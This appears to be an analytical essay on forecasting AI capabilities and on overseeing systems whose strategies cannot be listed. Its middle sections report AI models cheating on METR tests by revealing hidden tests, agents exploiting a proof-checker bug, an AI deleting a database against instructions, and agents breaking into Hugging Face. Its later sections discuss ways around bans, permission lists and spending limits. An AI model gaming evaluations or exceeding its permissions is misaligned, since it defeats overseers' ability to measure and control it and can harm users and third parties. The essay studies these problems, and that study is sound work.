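The cost of laboratory tests limits how many drugs a company can discover in a year, and a forecaster can estimate that number without knowing which drugs they will be. Forecasts about AI also differ in how much the forecaster has to know beforehand:

| Forecast | Example | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| How fast a known measure rises | Next year's best score on a coding test | The measure and its past values |
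| When a named ability arrives | The year an AI first breaks into a particular test network | A description of the ability and some sign of how close current systems are |
| Which unnamed abilities will appear | A use of AI that nobody has thought of yet | A description that nobody can give yet |

Being able to forecast progress in one ability is little help in forecasting others. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the 2015 scores, but had no way to tell that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

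### Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

In chess, the expected score of a player rated $d$ points above the opponent is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A chess player with a lead of 400 Elo points has an expected score of 0.91, so a spectator can be confident that the stronger player will win. But the spectator can't predict all of that player's moves, because if she could, she could play just as well. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had trouble writing characters more intelligent than himself.

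The spectator's forecast depends on knowing the player's goal, on rules that define winning, and on a record of similar games. Outside a game, a capable system may reach the expected result in a way that changes what the result means, or cause an outcome the forecaster never considered.

People can still forecast an outcome when they can't list the methods that might produce it. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, this one had no deliberately planted way in, so even the designers had no list of routes. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in, but they were wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a typical run taking about 15 hours and costing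 $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, had failed every time.

### When a model scores in a way its testers did not expect

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure that forecasters extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert and then fit a logistic curve to the AI's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

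$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply that chance falls. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. If $\beta = 1$, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as $h$.

METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

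| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

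Each way of treating the cheating attempts measures something different. A model that steals the answers shows a real ability to find flaws in a test, but not the ability the testers wanted to measure. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which were the most informative ones. Tests of long tasks are scarce anyway. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, where cheating was not in dispute, Lee (2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

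Genewein and colleagues expect more of this, because people build automatic evaluators for the behaviour they anticipate. They describe a simulated conference at which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

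The set-up of a test can affect the result too. METR believes that the prompts in the testing software and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A test also can't measure much further improvement once a model scores close to the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and "saturates" the test. A far more capable later model could raise that score by only 0.1 percentage points.

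METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its own tests in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish, called its time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months. The new tasks also include work that needs judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). A rising time horizon is therefore a forecast about tasks with checkable answers, and may not apply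 to other work.

### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

Suppose testers run an agent for a month and group the ways it gets around their tests by kind. They see 30 kinds once, 12 kinds twice and 5 kinds three times, for a total of 47 kinds in 69 incidents. They can't describe the kinds they haven't seen, but they can estimate how many of those would turn up if they ran the same agent for another month.

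I. J. Good, who wrote the 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines, published a method for this with George Toulmin in 1956. Suppose incidents of one kind occur at random, $\lambda$ times a month on average. The probability of exactly $k$ incidents in a month is $P(k) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. The probability that the kind is absent in the first month and appears in the second is

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\left(\lambda - \frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + \frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots\right) = P(1) - P(2) + P(3) - \dots$$

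Nobody knows $\lambda$ for each kind. But adding up $P(1)$ over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and the testers have counted those. The same goes for kinds seen twice and three times. If $\Phi_k$ is the number of kinds seen $k$ times, the estimate for the second month is

$$\Phi_1 - \Phi_2 + \Phi_3 - \dots = 30 - 12 + 5 = 23.$$

The typical error is about $\sqrt{47 + 23} \approx 8$, so 15 or 31 new kinds would be no great surprise.

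For $t$ further months, the formula becomes $t\Phi_1 - t^2\Phi_2 + t^3\Phi_3 - \dots$, and it soon breaks down. New kinds can't arrive faster than at the start, when the rate is about 30 a month, because the common kinds turn up early:

| Further testing | Estimated new kinds | Most that could be expected |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 13 | 15 |
| One month | 23 | 30 |
| Two months | 52 | 60 |
| Three months | 117 | 90 |

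The estimate for three months is impossible. The method is useful for roughly doubling a sample, but people have to modify it to go much further.

It also assumes that every kind keeps the same rate in both months. Suppose the developer retrains the agent between the two months, and the new version has 40 additional tricks that each occur about once every two months. The testers should then see about $40 \times (1 - e^{-1/2}) \approx 16$ more new kinds, or 39 instead of 23. No formula could predict this increase from the first month's counts, because they would be the same whether the update added 40 tricks or none.

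However, growth doesn't always spoil the estimate. Some urns that gain new colours as people draw from them produce the same sequences as urns with a fixed list of colours, and the method works for those. It fails when the rates change in ways the earlier sample could not reflect, as they do when an agent gets a new tool or a password.

Even a correct count gives no idea what the new kinds will be. Twenty-two of them might be harmless ways to skip a slow test, and the remaining one might expose customers' data. The count also depends on how finely the testers sort the incidents, and they may put a new kind of incident in an existing category.

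### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

A forecaster might hope to avoid counting abilities by asking whether AI progress as a whole will accelerate. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), gives a more careful argument:

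1. People will build an AI at the human level by an *extendible* method, one that its users can improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. They, or the AI, will extend the method and build a system more intelligent than any human.
3. That system will be better at designing AI, so it will extend the method further, and so on.

Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to produce ever more intelligent children, so it isn't extendible. Writing and training computer programs might be an extendible method. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision could prevent an intelligence explosion.

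A method can be extendible at every step and still produce only a limited total improvement. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows without limit. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, even though every generation improves on the one before. To rule out shrinking gains like these, Chalmers relies on the idea that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence.

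David Thorstad argues against this idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He says that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, that one slow part of the research process can hold back the rest, and that computing power and energy run into physical and economic limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. These are reasons to doubt fast growth over many generations, but they don't rule out a few large jumps, which might be enough to matter a great deal.

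Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the dispute into something people can measure. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to train an equally good model. Let $C$ be the capability of the models. An *elasticity* $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ when $X$ rises by 1%. Progress speeds up by itself, with no extra staff or computers, if

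$$\varepsilon_{\dot A, A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A, C}\,\varepsilon_{C, A} > 1,$$

where $\dot A$ is the rate at which new improvements arrive. The term on the left covers how past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The product covers the feedback from AI, in which better algorithms give better models and better models find better algorithms. So even an AI that does all of the research need not cause an explosion, because the sum can stay below 1 if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

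To estimate this, they rearrange the condition into a product of three factors: the return to research, the effect of capability on research effort, and the effect of efficiency on capability. The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and the data leave it very uncertain. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, the highest estimate they cite, the return is $\ln 10/\ln 3 \approx 2.1$.

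Using their preferred figures, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop can sustain itself only if each additional point on Epoch's capability index, which combines many test scores, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. That makes $s$ about 0.6, which is too low.

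A loop of that strength can still speed things up a lot. Suppose growing staff and computing power would produce growth at a rate $g_0$ without feedback. Feedback adds $s$ times the current growth rate $g$, so in the long run

$$g = g_0 + sg, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g = \frac{g_0}{1-s}.$$

With $s = 0.6$, growth eventually becomes 2.5 times as fast, and with $s = 0.9$, ten times as fast. Someone who sees progress double in speed therefore can't conclude that it would continue without more staff and computers.

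Cunningham and colleagues also show how a real acceleration could stop. Suppose training has two parts and the resources they need add up, so that $1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2$, and AI can improve only the second. If both start at 1, making the second part ten times as efficient raises $A$ from 0.5 to 0.91. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises $A$ only to 0.99, and no further improvement to that part can take $A$ past 1. They think AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in choosing a new design. Progress might also accelerate only on "narrow" capabilities that help AI research, while the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy grow as before. But better models can also speed progress by earning more money, which buys more computers and data, and this loop is already running inside AI companies.

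### Frictions on the way to superhuman AI

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow progress: a shortage of data, rising costs, limits of neural networks, harder research, dependence on human concepts, poor evaluation and deliberate slowdowns. They suggest possible remedies for each and say that nobody yet knows which of the seven would stop progress and which would only delay it.

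They reply to Thorstad's point about harder research that AI researchers are easy to copy. Keeping computer chips improving at the usual pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. If the usable computing power for AI grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a lab could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. The extra researchers would help only with the thinking. Experiments would still take time, and in a search that follows the cost law from *NOVA*, each further discovery takes more attempts than the last.

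An AI's dependence on human concepts matters most for abilities that nobody has named yet. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and think such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or a concept of gravity. If they are right, a system could get much better at every existing test without producing the new ideas that forecasters find hardest to foresee. But they also think that large groups of such systems might overcome the limits of any single one.

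### What the companies' figures measure

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from inside the AI companies. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's internal capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI accounted for most of the change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess for AI's share of the change as about 80%, and its range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3.

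Anthropic's staff also estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This can fit with a doubling of overall progress. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12},$$

which equals 2 when $f$ is about 55%. Making that part of the work infinitely fast would raise the overall figure only to 2.2, so further acceleration would have to come from the other 45%. The staff gave their estimates in informal polls and interviews, however, and people are often poor judges of how long a job would have taken them without help.

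Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. The acceleration may also have other causes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam notes that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the rest.

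Naam prefers data on the jobs that employees give to AI. In that data, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's figures assume a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long. Real tasks also tend to be vaguer, which is part of what Naam wants to measure but also helps make the numbers hard to compare.

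Two outside tests also found large gaps. Epoch, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index. METR compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models may do better. OpenAI gives GPT-6.2 Astra its "High" rating for self-improvement, and Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that this is the first model it has released with that rating.

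### How forecasts have fared

Small disagreements about a trend soon become large ones. The author of *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The forecast depended mostly on how long a doubling takes:

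| Doubling time | Horizon after 13 months, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019 to 2025) | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 48 hours |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours |

Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, halfway to the forecast. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, although METR had added the longer tasks by then.

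Others also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Forecasters have also expected too much. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, forecast that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. METR's new result is about a week, and Naam's figures for real work are much lower. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had since pushed back his forecast, but Mother Jones quotes him in November as saying that the intelligence explosion seems to be "happening in 2027 after all".

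These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people write about surprising misses more than about forecasts that came true. But they include misses in both directions on almost the same measure in the same year, which is a reason to use wide intervals and not to correct every forecast towards faster progress.

### Forecasts that need no list of abilities

In *AI #197*, Zvi comments on a run of recent advances in codebreaking and warns that anyone who says AI will do only the things on some list is "reasoning from a bad premise". But even without such a list, a forecaster can make claims that could turn out to be wrong.

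OpenAI has proposed tracking the *perplexity* of its base models, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that always assigns equal probability to eight possible continuations has a perplexity of 8. Measuring perplexity doesn't require separate tasks, a judge or a list of abilities, so new tricks for passing tests don't affect it much. But we can't tell from a drop from 8 to 7 what a model will be able to do.

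A test can also generate harder tasks as models improve. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, propose a simulated workshop in which a program creates building problems with more steps and constraints. A model's ceiling is the highest difficulty at which it solves 70% of the problems, and researchers can track how fast the ceiling moves. Such a test doesn't run out of hard problems, but every problem is about building things from parts the designers chose.

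Forecasters can also predict how often they will be surprised. Suppose that four of the last five major models turned out to have an important ability that nobody had tested for. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for a chance one knows only from past cases, puts the probability for the next model at

$$\frac{4 + 1}{5 + 2} \approx 71\%.$$

The rule treats the models as interchangeable, so its estimate would be too low if each model had more untested abilities than the last. A developer could still use the estimate to decide how much time to set aside for open-ended testing before a release.

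Mathematics and physics support some forecasts about what AI cannot do, whatever a system invents. Genewein and colleagues are confident that no AI will play provably perfect chess, because the search is too large for any computer. But a program can beat every human without playing perfectly, and for many problems we can only learn how good an approximation can be by looking for one. A proof that a task cannot be done perfectly is therefore weak evidence about whether a system will be able to do it well enough.

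## Controlling a system whose options cannot be listed

An overseer who can't foresee an AI's abilities has a harder job than a forecaster, because an action nobody thought of may do harm before anyone can forbid it. The overseer can ban certain actions, permit only certain actions, limit what the system can reach, or test it before release. These methods differ in how well they prevent harm from actions nobody has described.

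### Rich domains and uncontainable strategies

A *rich domain* is a setting that is too large and irregular for us to search fully and whose known rules do not let us easily exclude particular outcomes. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not a rich domain, because anyone can work through every possible game. Chess on paper meets only the first condition. Nobody can search all its games, but under the rules no move can put a second white king on the board.

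Yudkowsky's example of a rich domain is a chess game between two people in a real room. A player who wants to win can also annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. No one could ever be sure of having listed all such options.

Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't work out its possible strategies in advance. This is usually because the agent is more intelligent than they are, as in Vingean uncertainty. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a less competent agent can also surprise people if it searches among options they find hard to think about.

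In the strong form, people wouldn't recognise a successful strategy even if someone showed it to them. Arbital's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run river water over the floors, but a sketch of an air conditioner would look useless to them because they wouldn't know the physics behind it.

The difference matters if a person has to approve each of an AI's plans. A reviewer can handle the weaker form by reading every plan before the AI carries it out. With the strong form, the reviewer must either approve plans that nobody understands or reject them and lose whatever good they would have done.

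Strong uncontainability varies by subject. A LessWrong page, *strong uncontainability*, argues that human psychology is a likely case, because it is complicated and past ways of exploiting it were often surprising. Chemistry has firmer limits. We can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive chemicals. Such limits are reliable, but they don't rule out most of the outcomes an overseer worries about, such as password theft.

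### Why a banned action tends to come back

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imagined AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it gets smarter, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after they ban the known drugs, it plans to research a new one. Later bans lead it to consider paying people to administer heroin and advertising the drug to volunteers. Once it has become too capable for the programmers to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains directly.

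In symbols, the AI chooses whatever scores highest under a utility function $U_i$. The programmers see a bad result and subtract a penalty $P_i$:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i.$$

The penalty lowers the score of the plans it covers and leaves the rest of the function unchanged. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* notes that the banned behaviour probably had a high value for the AI. A very similar plan that the ban doesn't cover is therefore likely to score well too, and may be just as dangerous.

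Suppose 500 harmful plans score higher than the best harmless one, and the programmers have a 99% chance of finding and banning each of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that they ban all 500 is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. With only ten such plans, it would be about 90%. The chances are rarely independent, however, because one rule can ban hundreds of plans at once, and the programmers can miss hundreds through the same oversight.

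Arbital's argument has three premises: that the AI searches for ways to reach a goal, that it works in a rich domain, and that people can't define exactly what they want.

Paul, a commenter on Arbital's page, agrees that such patches would fail but expects reasonable developers to avoid designs that need them. The reply to him was that other designs will probably also end up choosing whichever option in a rich space scores highest on some measure. Self-improving systems lend this some support, because a loop that keeps whichever version scores best is itself a search, even if none of the versions pursues a goal of its own. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament again after the organisers changed the rules.

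The premise about rich domains is plausible for drugs, since many chemicals have similar effects. It fails for tic-tac-toe, where no other square can replace the centre. It can also fail for a ban within a rich domain, if every substitute depends on the same step and the overseer controls that step. For example, an agent may find endless ways to ask a bank for money, but none will work if the bank pays out only when a named person signs.

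The premise about definitions explains why nobody has to patch a chess program every time it finds a new way to win. Its programmers can define checkmate exactly. By contrast, "poisonous" covers an irregular collection of molecules that would take a very long description to specify. Arbital expresses doubt that people could convey all their values through labelled examples. Language models weaken the premise about definitions somewhat, because they learn many human concepts from text and can often apply an instruction such as "don't do anything like this" to cases that nobody listed. But a system that searches hard for high scores can still find the cases where a learned concept is wrong.

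### Lists of bans and lists of permissions

Let $A_t$ be the set of actions an agent could take at time $t$. With a list of bans $B$, the agent may do anything in $A_t$ that is not in $B$. With a list of permissions $P$, it may do only what is in both $A_t$ and $P$. The lists treat new actions in opposite ways:

| | List of bans | List of permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents an action on neither list | It may take the action | It may not |
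| The overseer forgets a harmful action | The agent may take it | The agent may not |
| The overseer forgets a useful action | The agent may take it | The agent may not |

If the set of available actions $A_t$ grows, the set of allowed actions can grow without limit when the system is only given bans, but it stays within $P$ when only the actions in $P$ are permitted. Arbital recommends permissions for this reason.

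Whether the agent itself or outside software enforces the list also matters. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, describe an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code, and OpenAI's Operator agent making a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In both cases, the limit depended on the agent's training or on the agent following instructions. Software that gave the first agent read-only access to the database would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided.

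A permission list allows unintended actions if one of its entries is too general. Suppose the list has a single entry, "run any program of up to 1,000 characters", and the agent can use 100 different characters. That entry covers $100^{1000} = 10^{2000}$ strings of the maximum length alone. Most aren't working programs, but some are programs that delete files, guess passwords or call other AI systems. Stix and colleagues point out that a system with permission to run arbitrary code can act without its user's knowledge, so in practice no human is in the loop.

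Permissions can also be unsafe in combination. An office assistant may need to read customer records and send email. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let it email the records to a stranger. The overseer could forbid the assistant from sending email after it opens a record, but 50 permitted tools make 1,225 pairs to consider, and longer sequences add more. A permission that was safe when the overseer granted it may also become unsafe when the surroundings change.

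### Limits on access and resources

Some limits work without a list of possible strategies. If a payment system refuses any purchase that would take an agent's total spending above €100, the agent can't spend more than that, however many new ways of spending money it invents. The same kind of limit works for computing time, memory and the amount of data that leaves a building.

One proposal is to let a very capable AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million messages ($2^{20}$), while sending a one-kilobyte program would take 8,000 answers. But limiting how much the AI can communicate doesn't limit the harm each answer can do. A single false "yes" about whether a bridge is safe could kill people. Spending limits have a similar weakness. An agent limited to €100 may be able to rent a server and use it to earn more money, so the limit has to cover earnings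 too. It also has to cover copies and successors, since a thousand agents with €100 each have €100,000 between them.

Stix and colleagues organise such limits around three things:

- **Deployment context:** what the system is for and where it runs. Scanning old documents for an army is less dangerous than helping it choose targets.
- **Affordances:** what the system can use to affect the world, such as an email service.
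- **Permissions:** what the system is authorised to do with those affordances. It might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

They recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions that its task requires, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. This approach doesn't require agreement about which capabilities are dangerous. But they also advise overseers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, and nobody can list all of those for a general tool such as a programming language. An overseer can more easily ask which files and machines the tool can reach, for example, and how much money it can spend.

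Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken over time. The limits make a system less useful, so companies and governments will have reasons to relax them. Advanced systems may also find a way around the limits or persuade people to grant more access. For example, an engineer can remove a spending limit in seconds if a message convinces her that it is blocking important work.

### Could a program check every AI for safety?

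Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no perfect check is possible. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine correctly whether a given program will harm people when run on a given input. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone.
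2. When $T$ finishes, it does something harmful.

The new program harms people if and only if $T$ eventually finishes. Harm could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so Harm can't exist.

This proves that nobody can write a checker that is right about all programs. To apply the result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, so predicting what it will do includes predicting what any program will do.

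*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs.

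Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as software for scheduling trains, but think that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary either. Today's coding agents fall in between, since they write and run many kinds of program. A time limit guarantees that each program stops, but not that it is harmless.

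The result also depends on how strictly one defines containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and *allow it to act otherwise*. Without the second requirement, containment is easy in theory, because a checker can reject every program that it can't prove harmless. It will never approve a harmful program, provided that its definition of harm is right, but it will reject many harmless ones. Those mistaken rejections are consistent with Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion that any practical method must accept some rate of error.

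An overseer may not need to predict harm. The program in the proof contains an explicit command that harms people, so the overseer could wait until the program reaches that command and refuse to run it. Real programs do harm through ordinary steps, such as sending a message or opening a valve, rather than an explicit command, so the overseer has to recognise which steps are dangerous. That requires defining harm, which would remain a problem even if someone could predict which programs finish.

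In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building safety into a system's structure. Designers can build an unlimited number of safe systems by starting with a few components proven safe and combining them only in ways proven to preserve safety. In one such structure, a judge checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless standard answer. This works for any model that is guaranteed to finish running, but its safety depends on the judge's accuracy.

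The guarantee may no longer hold when a developer puts the model in a loop. A language model that must stop after a fixed number of words always finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the model may not. The judge also approved each output separately, and a hundred acceptable outputs may add up to an unacceptable plan. Melo and colleagues therefore want every agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, for example by using a counter. A self-improving agent must not be able to edit that counter.

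They also claim that if a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if its inputs have a limited length. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs $T$ for $n$ steps, and prints a harmful message only if $T$ has finished by then. The program always halts, but deciding whether it ever prints the message requires deciding whether $T$ ever finishes, which is Turing's problem. If the inputs have at most 100 bits, a tester could in principle try all of them, but there are more than $10^{30}$.

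### Safety arguments based on missing abilities

A developer can also argue that a system is safe because it isn't able to do serious harm. This is an *inability argument*, and it has roughly this form:

1. The system could cause a certain harm only if it had a certain capability.
2. It failed every test of that capability.
3. So it can't cause that harm.

The first step requires someone to know every route to the harm. Stix and colleagues find no consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, which smaller skills make them up, or what level of each is dangerous. For example, researchers disagree about whether an AI that spreads on its own would have to be able to copy itself. Companies usually set a separate threshold for each capability, but two capabilities that are each below their thresholds might be dangerous together.

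The thresholds also measure different things. Stix and colleagues quote one from Anthropic that a model crosses when it can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A Google DeepMind threshold applies to a model that has already accelerated AI development substantially compared with historical rates. Testers can look for the first ability before they release a model, but the second threshold gives a late warning because the acceleration must already have happened.

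Failed tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, since a system that fails 100 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, it would succeed about 30 times in 1,000 attempts after release. More test attempts reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help if testers give the system worse tools than its users will.

A self-improving system adds the problem that it may gain the capability after the test. Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that a new tool or stored procedure gives an agent the missing ability. After a year, the chance that it has the ability is

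$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 41\%.$$

If the developer repeats the test every four weeks and it never misses the ability, the agent will have the ability for about two weeks on average before anyone notices.

One remedy is to treat a test result as valid only for the configuration $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ of parameters and scaffold that was tested. The developer can record a digital fingerprint of both and withdraw the system's access whenever either changes, until someone repeats the test. That would be practical for a model updated every few months. For an agent that writes a new tool every hour, the developer would have to automate the tests or let the agent keep new tools only inside a restricted environment.

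The tests can be dangerous because testers have to run a system before they know what it can do. METR reported in August 2026 that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Approving a successor without predicting its actions

An AI that builds a more capable successor has the same problem as its human overseers. Because of Vingean uncertainty, it cannot list everything the successor will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how the AI could still have good reason to trust the successor. The natural approach is to reason about how the successor chooses its actions. For example, the AI might establish that the successor takes an action only after proving that it is safe.

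Suppose both agents use the same formal system of reasoning, $T$. Let $\text{Safe}(a)$ mean that action $a$ is safe, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $\varphi$. To approve the successor without knowing its actions, the first agent needs to prove, for every action $a$,

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a).$$

In words, if the successor can prove that an action is safe, then it is safe. This is a very strong requirement, though it looks minimal for a system one already uses. Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic, states that if $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ can already prove $\varphi$.

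The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Add the assumption that $\varphi$ is false, and call the larger system $T'$.
2. $T'$ can then prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
3. That is the same as proving that $T'$ is consistent, since adding "not $\varphi$" to $T$ leads to a contradiction only if $T$ proves $\varphi$.
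4. So $T'$ proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. $T$ therefore proves $\varphi$.

If the first agent could prove the trust condition for every action, $T$ would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. So an agent whose system proves only true statements can't give blanket approval to a successor that uses the same system.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let $T_1$ be some basic system, $T_2$ the same system with the added assumption that whatever $T_1$ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can trust one that uses $T_4$, which can trust one that uses $T_3$. But self-improvement should make reasoning stronger, and here each generation uses a weaker system than the one before, reaching $T_1$ after four successors.

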